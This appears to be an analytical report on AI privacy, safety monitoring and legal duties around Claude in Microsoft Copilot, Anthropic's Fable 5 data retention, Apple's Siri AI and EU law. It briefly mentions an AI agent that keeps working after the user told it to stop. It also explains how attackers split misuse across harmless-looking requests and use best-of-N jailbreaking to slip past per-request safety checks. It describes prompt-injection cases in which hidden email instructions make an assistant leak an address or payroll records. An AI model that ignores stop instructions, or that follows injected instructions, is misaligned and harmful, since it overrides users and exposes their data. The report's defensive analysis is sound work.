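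Microsoft can also argue that silence is a normal way for businesses to accept a new subprocessor. European data law lets a customer authorise subprocessors in general terms, as long as the processor announces additions and gives the customer time to object. Administrators are paid to read such announcements, so their silence is better evidence of agreement than a home user's.

Not opting out is still fairly weak evidence that a company approved of Claude, because administrators receive so many announcements that they may have missed this one. ChangePilot's selection for December alone lists ten changes to Microsoft 365, four of which it marks as definitely requiring action.

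A company can offer a choice of models without turning them on. From January, European administrators could enable Claude in a few clicks or leave it off. Microsoft then asked even customers who had already agreed to do so again under the new contract. In December it will treat customers who have said nothing as having agreed, including British customers whose data will reportedly go to the US.

Turning Claude off also removes more features than it used to. In January, Berry wrote that customers who did so would lose little except Anthropic's agents for creating Office files. By June, they would also lose Cowork and AI in SharePoint. Berry nonetheless advised companies with unanswered questions about their data to disable Claude immediately.

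Employees may also get less say over which model they use. They already cannot choose the model in Cowork or AI in SharePoint, and Berry expects the platform to make more of these choices as the differences between models narrow. That would make customers depend less on OpenAI and more on Microsoft.

Microsoft could instead ask administrators to decide the next time they open the admin center, and keep Claude off until they answer. Its customers would then have a clear record of who agreed and when. But employees of a small firm whose administrator rarely signs in might wait months for a tool they would have liked.

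## Claude Fable 5 in Copilot: misuse monitoring against data promises

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required businesses to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. Many businesses had bought AI services on the promise of zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither. Microsoft made an exception to its defaults for Claude and offered Fable 5 in Copilot as a preview that was off by default everywhere. It also reportedly kept the model from its own employees while lawyers studied the terms.

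### What Anthropic keeps and for how long

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to approved partners, but has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that the company also needs to store conversations because some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. This requirement changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that the requirement overrode agreements these customers had already negotiated. They could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

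Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It may store flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven years. However, Anthropic promises in *Covered Models* to keep the data for "at least 30 days", while Microsoft's documentation gives "up to 30 days", according to Cyberdine Systems' *Copilot*. A compliance officer who has to record a maximum period would need Anthropic to clarify this.

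Anthropic said it would not use the data to train new models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Its employees cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter.

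Copilot adds passages from the company's mail and files to the prompt. If a lawyer asks Fable 5 to summarise a dispute, Anthropic may therefore store parts of a client's emails for 30 days. The lawyer has seen a warning about retention, but the client has not.

### A preview that was off everywhere

itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* reproduces Microsoft's notice to administrators. Fable 5 came to Copilot Cowork in early June for customers in Microsoft's early-access programme, with a limited private preview in Excel and PowerPoint. An administrator had to enable it and could restrict it to chosen users. Those users would then see a message that "your prompts and responses are retained by the model provider". Microsoft advised administrators to explain the retention to staff before turning the model on.

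Anthropic is Microsoft's subprocessor for other Claude models in Copilot, but for Fable 5 it acted as an independent processor, handling data under its own contract with the customer. Microsoft told customers that the model provider, not Microsoft, controlled how their data was stored and processed, and that this might happen outside their region. Microsoft had closed an earlier independent-processor setting for Claude on May 1, less than six weeks before the arrangement returned with Fable 5.

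Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss hosting company, points out that ticking one box in the admin center changes whom a customer has a contract with. It does not blame Microsoft, which labels these models clearly and leaves them off by default, but it worries that an administrator will tick the box without realizing that this is a decision. Even so, an administrator who ticks a box has given better evidence of consent than one who missed a notice.

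The word "preview" made the choice harder to understand. Microsoft described Fable 5 in Copilot as suitable for evaluation, not production work. But on the day the model was released, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) announced that it was "generally available" in GitHub Copilot, the assistant for programmers. The preview label in Microsoft 365 may therefore have reflected the contract as much as the model's readiness. In a later version of its guidance, Microsoft explained that "preview" describes readiness and does not by itself indicate who handles the data.

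Microsoft was more cautious with its own staff. Warren (2026) reported in The Verge on June 10 that Fable 5 was not listed in the versions of GitHub Copilot that Microsoft employees use. Other Claude models remained available because they ran under zero data retention. According to Techzine, the lawyers reviewing the policy were mainly concerned about customer information and other confidential data, and Microsoft had given no substantive response. The account relies on Warren's unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) attributed it to The Verge.

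Microsoft can reasonably say that it followed its own advice to customers to review the terms before enabling the model. But Microsoft has a legal department to do this, while a twelve-person accountancy firm has the same setting and probably nobody who can assess a second data-processing contract.

### How harmless-looking requests add up

Suppose a criminal steals an employee's password and uses the company's AI assistant to prepare a fake invoice. Over two weeks, in separate conversations, the criminal asks who approves large payments, when the finance director is on holiday and which suppliers are due to be paid, and then requests a polite reminder in the director's usual style. Honest employees make requests like these every day, so a safety check that examines each request separately has no good reason to block any of them.

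Some invented numbers show how much the combination matters. Suppose one account in 100,000 is in criminal hands, and a criminal is ten times as likely as an ordinary employee to make each of the four requests. Among users who make one of these requests, about 10,000 are innocent for every criminal. If the requests are independent, that falls to about ten among users who make all four, which is few enough to investigate. The real improvement would be smaller, because an employee arranging a genuine payment may well make all four requests.

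Even in this favourable example, most of the people flagged are innocent. Someone has to read what they wrote to clear them, and under Anthropic's standard terms their conversations may be kept for up to two years.

Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can catch the crudest version without storing any text by counting each account's blocked requests. Attempts spread over many accounts are harder to connect.

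The same problem arises without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop. Each step may look normal on its own, so the fault can be seen only from the order of events.

| Method | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one request at a time | An openly harmful request, or a conversation that turns harmful, if the request includes the earlier messages | A plan divided among separate conversations or accounts |
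| The developer's 30-day log | Repeated attempts and related requests, including some from different accounts | A plan that unfolds over several months; requests to other developers' models |
| The distributor's own monitoring | Signs of a stolen password, such as an unusual sign-in; activity across all the models in its product | The same attacker's activity on other companies' services |

### Whether Microsoft could do the monitoring

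According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 already stores Copilot conversations, and administrators can set how long to keep them. A customer that enables Fable 5 allows a second company to hold a record of its employees' prompts, usually in addition to the one Microsoft 365 already stores.

For the fake invoice, Microsoft may have better evidence than Anthropic. It can tell that the employee's account signed in from an unfamiliar device, and it can connect the requests even if the criminal switches between OpenAI's models and Claude. Anthropic knows more about how people try to misuse its models, and it can compare attempts against customers of different distributors. It is unclear how far it can do this, because Anthropic says retained data from Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform stays in those companies' clouds.

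Microsoft could in principle run Anthropic's detection software on the records it already holds and report only serious cases. A second company would then not need to store customers' text. But Anthropic would have to share its methods for detecting misuse with a competitor and trust it to act on the results. In Foundry, Microsoft offers its own guardrails and monitoring tools alongside Fable 5. These help customers supervise the applications they build, which is a different task from tracing one attacker across many customers.

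### Confidentiality and the case for keeping records

Banks, hospitals and law firms had practical objections to the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 of them. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Rules also limit who can read privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic may not be allowed to read it.

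Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court. Sharing them with an outsider can forfeit that protection, although courts often make an exception for contractors who help the lawyer. Anthropic stores the text partly to enforce its own rules, which makes the exception harder to rely on. Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because the law protects them only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.

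Stored text can also outlast the promised period. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, whose conversations it had never stored.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data violates European data protection law. That law allows a company to store personal data for a limited time if it has a lawful reason, though a particular customer's obligations may still rule out such storage.

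Monitoring can be justified even for a respectable bank that is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, because criminals with stolen passwords can work from inside its account. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and that some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. With the announcement, it published neither a count of these cases nor an estimate of how many it would have missed by checking requests one at a time. The argument for looking across requests is sound, but outsiders cannot judge how much abuse the 30-day log has stopped.

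### Compromises on offer

On August 19, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem but does not receive the text, and the customer can investigate using its own records. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing the system. OpenAI now lists it in its developer documentation and requires customer-controlled storage for zero retention.

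About two weeks later, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it. Warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

Both systems still require software to read the text, so customers have to trust that the software sends out only what the developer has described. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, does not keep requests, so there is no history to search for patterns.

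Sending warnings to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a password, because the customer wants to stop the thief. But if the customer is the abuser, such as a front company set up to run extortion campaigns, it would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing who is eligible, and its real-time checks and enforcement still apply. OpenAI's design deals with the problem more directly because OpenAI also receives a signal and can cut the customer off.

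A developer could instead store only the requests that a classifier flags. OpenAI already does this for images of apparent child sexual abuse, which it must report by law, even when the customer has zero data retention. This works for such images because a single one is enough to be flagged, but in the invoice example the classifier would not flag any single request, so the developer would have no stored requests to connect.

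Eligible organisations that accept storage by Anthropic can add their own encryption keys and receive a log of who accessed their data.

### What has changed since June

Anthropic relaxed the 30-day rule when it released Fable 5.1 at the end of August. Until the new safeguards are ready, eligible business customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this exception, for example in response to misuse. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, including users of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. In late November, Anthropic still described Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a system it was introducing in phases.

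Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls the original rule an "unforced error" and quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, who had predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". The exception also weakens Anthropic's argument that it needed logs from every customer, because it gave up the logs for some customers before the replacement was generally available. Anthropic may have judged that the companies it selected posed little risk, but a thief could still steal a password from one of them.

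Customers who get Claude through another company's product also depend on that company for the exception. Anthropic says certain products built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible customers. GitHub (2026) did so for certain enterprise customers when it added Fable 5.1 to GitHub Copilot in September. Microsoft added Fable 5.1 to Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio that month, but does not appear to have announced the same exception there. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will support Foundry, but Anthropic did not name Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products at the announcement.

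Microsoft's guidance still lists models with data retention as off by default, even in regions where other Claude models are on. The December 9 change should therefore not turn on Fable with data retention for a European company that has made no choice, but an administrator would be wise to check both settings.

Microsoft does not appear to have said whether its own employees can now use Fable, and no public report has confirmed that the restriction ended. If Microsoft qualifies for zero data retention, the reported reason for the restriction would no longer apply.

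## Siri AI: an Apple assistant built with Google's models

Apple built its own models for Siri AI with Google's help, but it sells the assistant purely as an Apple product. Microsoft, by contrast, names Anthropic as the model's developer when it offers Claude in Copilot. Siri AI can search the user's messages and files, take account of what is on the screen and act inside other apps. Apple released it with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, more than two years after first announcing a Siri with these abilities.

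### What Google contributed

Apple and Google announced their agreement on January 12, 2026, in a joint statement that said the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). On June 8 Apple presented five models, which it called "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The same day Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*.

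These statements are compatible. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, points out that Google uses the name Gemini both for a family of models and for the assistant on Android phones. Federighi ruled out the assistant, its app code, Google Search and the models that Google deploys to its own customers. He did not rule out using Gemini models to help train Apple's, which his colleague Amar Subramanya described. Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data and "refined" them using answers from Google's strongest Gemini models, a technique called distillation. For example, a large model might write thousands of good email replies, which a smaller model would learn to imitate.

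| Model | Where it runs | What Apple says it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | On the device | Successor to the general on-device model of 2025 |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time) | On Apple's most capable devices | More expressive voices, better dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Requests that need a larger model and a fast answer |
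| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

The largest gap in this account is the origin of Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five models. Subramanya said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Apple writes that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" and that it trained them on cloud TPUs, Google's AI chips. Apple does not say whether that foundation contains any of Gemini's parameters. NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google", which suggests a larger role for Google than Apple's wording does.

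If Cloud Pro is an adapted Gemini model, Google's published tests of Gemini are fairly informative about its likely abilities and faults. They are much less informative if Apple trained Cloud Pro from scratch and used Gemini only as a teacher model.

InfoQ (2026) noted in July that Apple and Google had not disclosed the price, the amount of computing capacity or which Google Cloud regions were involved.

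### Where a request runs

Apple's System Orchestrator software decides which model handles a request, based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. It can use an index of the user's content, what is on the screen and actions that apps make available. Questions about current events go to a knowledge service that Apple built itself. A request to set a timer will probably not need a server, while a request to plan a trip around several emails and a calendar might go to Cloud Pro.

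Requests that leave the device go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and then discard it. Technical controls must enforce this, so that users do not have to rely on a written policy. Engineers must have no special access to a running server, even to fix a fault. An attacker must not be able to target one person's data without attacking the whole system. Apple must publish the server software so that outside researchers can check these promises.

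Until June 2026 the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Cloud Pro, which processes some of the most personal requests, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres. Apple relies partly on confidential computing, a hardware technique that hides data from the machine's owner. Researchers have found ways around such hardware before, so Apple adds other protections. It keeps a permanent register of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak data, it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers that the software is genuine. Apple devices send requests only to software that Apple has approved.

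Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google Cloud in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, confirm that Apple and Google built this platform together. If the platform works as they describe, Google cannot read the data it processes. Google would then be unable to see how the model behaves in use, even though it helped make the model and runs the data center.

The protections were not all in place from the start. Apple wrote in its post about the models that it was "maintaining the same guarantees" in Google Cloud, but wrote in its security post that the system there would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. People who tested Siri AI in June may therefore have had less protection than the first post implied. Apple also promised an updated security guide for later in the year. Researchers would need it to check the finished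 system.

The undisclosed regions could be a problem for businesses. A company that has promised clients that their data will stay in one country cannot tell from these announcements where a Cloud Pro request would go. Apple can answer that nobody there can read or keep the data, but a contract that names a country may not make an exception for this.

### What Apple cannot see

Anthropic kept conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across several requests. Private Cloud Compute has no such history. Apple's original 2024 design also hides who is asking. The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company and presents a single-use credential that does not identify the user. Repeated attempts by one user at a forbidden request therefore look unrelated when they reach the servers.

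To counter this, Apple can limit how many credentials a device receives, and it uses guardrail models to check individual requests and answers for harmful content. But a plan divided into harmless-looking parts would pass those checks, and Apple would have no record to examine afterwards if the police or a victim asked. Apple has accepted this in order to make a privacy promise that neither Microsoft nor Google makes for its office assistant.

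The same design makes ordinary errors hard to find, as the false news summaries of 2024 had already shown. Siri AI improves on those summaries in one respect, because its new app lets people return to past conversations. Someone who discovers a week later that Siri AI gave them the wrong departure time can still find the answer and report it.

Apple can also collect data from users who opt in. In October, MacRumors found a setting called Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence in a test version of the Apple TV software. It lets users share their "text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation, and Translate" with Apple, and its description says this will help improve Apple's foundation models. In June, Apple had written that it does not use "user interactions" to train those models. Apple may use the shared data only to test the models, or the June promise may cover only people who have not opted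 in.

Apple can look for common mistakes in shared conversations, but reviewers would have to read a very large number of them to find a rare mistake. People who agree to share may also use Siri differently from those who refuse, for instance by asking fewer questions about their health. The setting does not reveal misuse, because anyone planning a fraud will leave it off.

### What Apple measured

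In June, Apple published evidence that people prefer its new models to the old ones. In side-by-side comparisons, Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6 percent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on about 31 percent. The gap was much wider for AFM 3 Cloud, which won 64.7 percent of comparisons and lost 8.7 percent. For dictation, graders chose the new system 44.7 percent of the time and the old one 17.6 percent. Cloud Pro scored about 10 percent better than AFM 3 Cloud on overall satisfaction with text answers.

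These comparisons do not show how often the models are wrong. Graders assessed truthfulness among other qualities, but Apple gave no separate figure for it. A model can beat its predecessor on two prompts out of three and still invent a fact in one answer out of twenty. Apple also compared the models only with its own, so the results do not show how Siri AI compares with ChatGPT or Gemini.

In the safety section of the post, Apple states that its latest models "show significant progress" but gives no results. It describes a list of sensitive topics, training in many languages, guardrail models for particular languages, and attacks by human testers, with native speakers refining the tests. In 2024, by contrast, Apple reported how often its first models gave harmful answers to hostile prompts and compared them with other companies' models.

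Apple promised more detail, including updated evaluations, in a technical report "later this summer". In 2025, Apple published the equivalent report by July 17, about five weeks after announcing that year's models. The 2026 report does not appear to be public as of early December, almost three months after Siri AI reached phones. Apple may still publish it, but buyers and researchers have had to do without it while the models were least familiar.

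Neither company appears to have published tests of Apple's models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. This matters little for the small on-device models, which are probably too weak to help much. The case for testing Cloud Pro is stronger, though people disagree about how capable it is. Subramanya's comparison with frontier Gemini models suggests it is capable enough that developers would normally run such tests. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considers Apple's models "vastly behind" those of the leading American laboratories on benchmarks and would not use Siri AI in place of ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions.

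### Prompt injection, the more immediate risk

Even a mediocre model can do damage if it can read private data and act on it. Viticci lists these abilities as Siri AI's advantages over stronger rivals. The assistant is built into the device, has a store of knowledge about the owner, and can retrieve data from apps and take actions in them, including apps from other companies.

Suppose a parent asks Siri AI what the school has sent this week, and one of the emails is a forgery with a hidden instruction to text the family's address to an outside number. If the model followed the instruction and could send messages without the parent's confirmation, Private Cloud Compute would not prevent this, because it protects data on the servers and the message would leave from the phone as an ordinary text. Apple would also have no server log to help it find other victims.

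Apple described this danger in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), which warned that researchers had shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos, or to change files and account settings without consent. Apple was arguing about other companies' assistants, but Siri AI has the same kind of access. Apple may well have better defences than a rival's app would, since it controls both the operating system and the list of permitted actions. However, it has not published an attack success rate for Siri AI, so nobody outside the company can judge how much better its defences are.

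### Whose safety policy applies

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which the company must add safeguards, and Google publishes test results for its leading Gemini models. According to Federighi, however, Siri AI contains none of the models that Google deploys to customers. Google's results therefore describe the teacher models, and a distilled student model can differ from them in ways that matter for safety. It may learn their abilities without their refusals, particularly if the training examples contained few dangerous requests. Researchers at Princeton and other institutions showed in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless.

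Apple's four principles for responsible AI are to give users useful tools, represent people fairly, design with care and protect privacy. These aims are reasonable, but they include no threshold at which Apple would hold a model back, and Apple does not appear to have published a framework like Google's. It did join the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2024, which include testing models before release and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits.

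Apple is the natural company to hold accountable for Siri AI because it did the final training, controls the server software and decides when to release updates. Google may still share responsibility. If Apple's models learned a harmful behavior from Gemini's answers, Apple could train it out of them, but only Google could correct it in Gemini. The joint statement does not say whether Google tests Apple's models, or whether either company must tell the other about faults it finds. Whether the law would treat Apple as the developer of a new model is a separate question.

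Apple has published quality ratings for the models in Siri AI, but neither Apple nor Google appears to have published safety results for them. Users of Claude in Copilot have somewhat more information. As far as is publicly known, Microsoft supplies Anthropic's models without retraining them, so customers can read Anthropic's tests of the same model.

### The missing off switch

Apple partly staged the release of Siri AI. Early testers had to join a waitlist, according to *Apple Intelligence & Siri menu missing on Hong Kong iPhone 16e*, a post on Apple's developer forum. The public release came 14 weeks after the first test version. AppleInsider reported before the announcement that Apple would label the new Siri a beta and that an internal version had a switch to turn it off.

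In the released software, the assistant is named "Siri AI (Beta)" and is the default. Owners can switch back to "Siri Classic", but at least one user found that option in the Screen Time restrictions, which many people know only as parental controls. The same menu has a setting that blocks the AI writing tools. The Screen Time restrictions are off by default.

iOS 27 no longer has the single switch for Apple Intelligence as a whole. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* compared the settings pages of iOS 26 and the first test version of iOS 27, and found the switch only in the older one. macOS 27 lacks it too. According to MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026), Mac owners can still turn off individual features, but the models stay on the drive.

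After iOS 27 was released, people complained that the update turned Apple Intelligence features back on for those who had disabled them with the old switch. Something similar had happened in March 2025 with a minor update, iOS 18.3.2. MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) reported that the update showed a welcome screen whose only button was "Continue", and that pressing it turned Apple Intelligence on regardless of the earlier setting. In 2025, though, owners could still turn everything off again in Settings.

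An opt-out is of little use if an update undoes it, especially to someone who opted out for a professional reason. A therapist who turned off Apple Intelligence in 2025 to keep a promise to her patients would have to check her phone after each update, and in iOS 27 she would have to find several settings instead of one.

The models also take up storage. MacRumors put the figure at up to 7 gigabytes on an iPhone in 2025, and at more than 12 on a Mac in October 2026. Twelve gigabytes is almost 5 percent of the drive in a 256-gigabyte Mac. Manual do Usuário also raised a concern about memory, because its writer's Mac has only 8 gigabytes.

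John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, had little sympathy for such complaints in June. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him comparing the request for a master switch to a request to turn off Spotlight, the search function built into Apple's devices. The comparison has some merit, because Spotlight supports many parts of the system, most people never think about it, and it does little until someone searches. If language models become an ordinary component in the same way, a switch for all of them would be as odd as a switch for all spell-checking, and using it would break features in ways few people could predict.

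Tsai, a Mac developer, replied that people *can* turn off Spotlight's index and interface, and that this is a good thing. The two also differ more than the comparison suggests, because Spotlight finds existing text, whereas Siri AI writes new text and can take actions. Apple itself has made search and Siri AI harder to tell apart, as Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register complained in a passage that Tsai quotes. In the June test version, pressing Enter after typing a search made Siri write an answer, and reaching an ordinary web search took several taps.

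Keeping the switch appears to have been technically possible. In October the programmer Om Lahore released RemoveMacAI, a free tool that turns the features off, deletes the models and stops the Mac from downloading them again. It relies largely on restrictions that Apple already provides for organisations that manage their employees' computers. It leaves the Mac's main security protection on, and its changes are reversible. Apple could offer home users the same option in Settings.

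Gruber himself acknowledged two of the objections when he wrote about the tool in October. He noted that a dozen gigabytes is a meaningful amount of space on a small drive, and that some institutions with rules against AI are refusing to install macOS 27 until they can remove Apple Intelligence. Those institutions also cannot buy new Macs that require macOS 27 or later.

Apple does not appear to have restored the switch or publicly explained why it removed it. Tsai was still adding to his post on November 20. By then, volunteers had built a website with instructions for disabling the features one by one.

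Many of the features do nothing until someone uses them, so the missing switch does not force anyone to talk to Siri AI. But without a switch, the fact that Apple Intelligence is running on a phone is little evidence that its owner wants it, whereas people who leave an ordinary default on have at least passed up a chance to turn it off.

### Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU

People in the European Union have the opposite complaint, because they cannot get Siri AI on an iPhone or iPad. They cannot get it on an Apple Watch either, because the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI. They can use it on a Mac or on Apple's Vision headset.

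The difference comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts extra duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under this law, but not the Mac's. Under Article 6(7), Apple must give other companies free access to the same features of a designated system that its own services use. If Siri AI can read the screen and send a message through another app, ChatGPT or Claude must be able to do so too, if the user agrees.

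Apple says this would be dangerous. In its June statement, it accused regulators of an "extreme interpretation" under which any AI system would get nearly unlimited access to a device, including the ability to read messages and make purchases without the user's continuing control. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants safely reach the same functions. The company proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

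The European Commission gives a different account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. In its *EU Citizens Q&A*, the Commission adds that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law and only asked for an exemption of 18 months or more. The Commission had no power to grant one, and thought such a long head start might entrench Apple in a market that is only now forming. It also notes that the law lets gatekeepers take security measures if these are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified.

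The Commission's and Apple's accounts both leave something out. The Commission is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but the law does attach a condition to the launch, and breaking the law can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Apple's decision was voluntary only in the sense that it could have met the condition or risked the fine. Apple's statement leaves out that the law allows for security measures and user consent. The real disagreement is about whether rivals must get access on the first day or can wait for 18 months, and whether the Trusted System Agent would then give them equal access. Apple's public description of the agent is too short for outsiders to judge whether it would.

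Apple's security argument is a serious one, because an assistant that can act in every app is an attractive target, and opening that access to many developers exposes some users to those with the weakest security. But the argument concerns competitors' assistants. It gives no reason to think Siri AI itself is unsafe, and Apple ships it to everyone else. The Commission is asking much the same of Google. In April it proposed measures that would let competing AI services carry out tasks in Android apps, such as sending an email or ordering food, as Gemini can.

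Some observers suspect that Apple had other motives. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as an attempt to pressure Brussels. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the law a pretext and argues that Siri AI was probably not finished, since the test version lacked many languages, including German. Apple could also have offered a version with fewer abilities, as Google has done with Gemini. These explanations are plausible but rest on inference, and Apple could have had both a sincere security concern and a commercial interest.

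The tone between Apple and the European Commission has softened since June. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke by video on June 30 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October 13, Apple was also saying it was working "constructively" with the EU, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026). Gurman's best case that month was a further wait of about five months, and in November mobiFlip guessed that Siri AI would arrive with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027.

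If it does, European iPhone owners will get an assistant that people elsewhere have already used for half a year. As in a staged rollout, they may benefit from others having found faults first, though how much will depend on how many faults Apple has been able to see.

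## How the law divides duties between developer and distributor

Data protection, AI safety and product liability laws each have their own rules about which company must do what, and one failure can fall under several of them. The duties do not always fall on the company whose name is on the product. Someone harmed by Siri AI would naturally complain to Apple, whatever Google contributed to its models, but the legal duty at issue may not be Apple's.

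Suppose a 40-person tax advisory firm in Leipzig uses an office assistant from one American company, the distributor, that runs on a model from another, the developer. An attacker emails the firm a message with hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak. The next time an employee asks the assistant a question, the model follows those instructions, and a file with pay and sickness records for a client's 400 employees ends up on the attacker's server. The distributor's filter should have blocked the outgoing link, and the developer's model should have ignored the instructions, so both companies contributed to the leak.

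| Law | Who must prevent the leak | Who must report it | Who must repair the fault | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | All three, each for its own part | Developer to distributor, distributor to tax firm, tax firm to the regulator and the 400 employees | Whichever company's security failed | Any of the three that shares responsibility |
| AI Act (EU) | The developer, but only for large-scale risks | The developer, if the leak counts as a serious incident | The developer, for the same risks | Nobody compensates the victims; regulators can impose fines |
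| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | The distributor, from December 2027 | The distributor, if the flaw is in a product the Act covers | The distributor, from December 2027 | As under the AI Act |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | No direct duty | Nobody | No direct duty, but a missing security update can create liability | Distributor and developer, but not for the exposure of data alone |
| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | The developer, but only for catastrophic risks | Nobody, because the leak is too small | Nobody | Nobody |
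| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer, if it signed | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The Digital Markets Act and other competition laws, Australian consumer law, and California's privacy statutes matter in other disputes over default AI features, but they do little to divide duties between developers and distributors.

### The data protection chain

The GDPR is the most useful of these laws to the people whose data is in the file. German law treats the tax firm as the controller of its clients' data, so the distributor is the firm's processor and the developer is normally a subprocessor. All three must take security measures that suit the risk. The firm cannot inspect the distributor's filters, but it can limit which files the assistant may search. A regulator would probably ask why the assistant could reach sickness records.

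A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably is with sickness records, the controller must also tell the people affected.

The 72 hours begin when the tax firm becomes aware of the breach. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for the earlier notices from developer to distributor and from distributor to firm, so these companies usually agree on one by contract. If nobody notices the leak, no deadline starts. A flaw also doesn't count as a breach if researchers find it before anyone exploits it, as apparently happened with EchoLeak.

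The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. The proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process when Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reviewed it in July.

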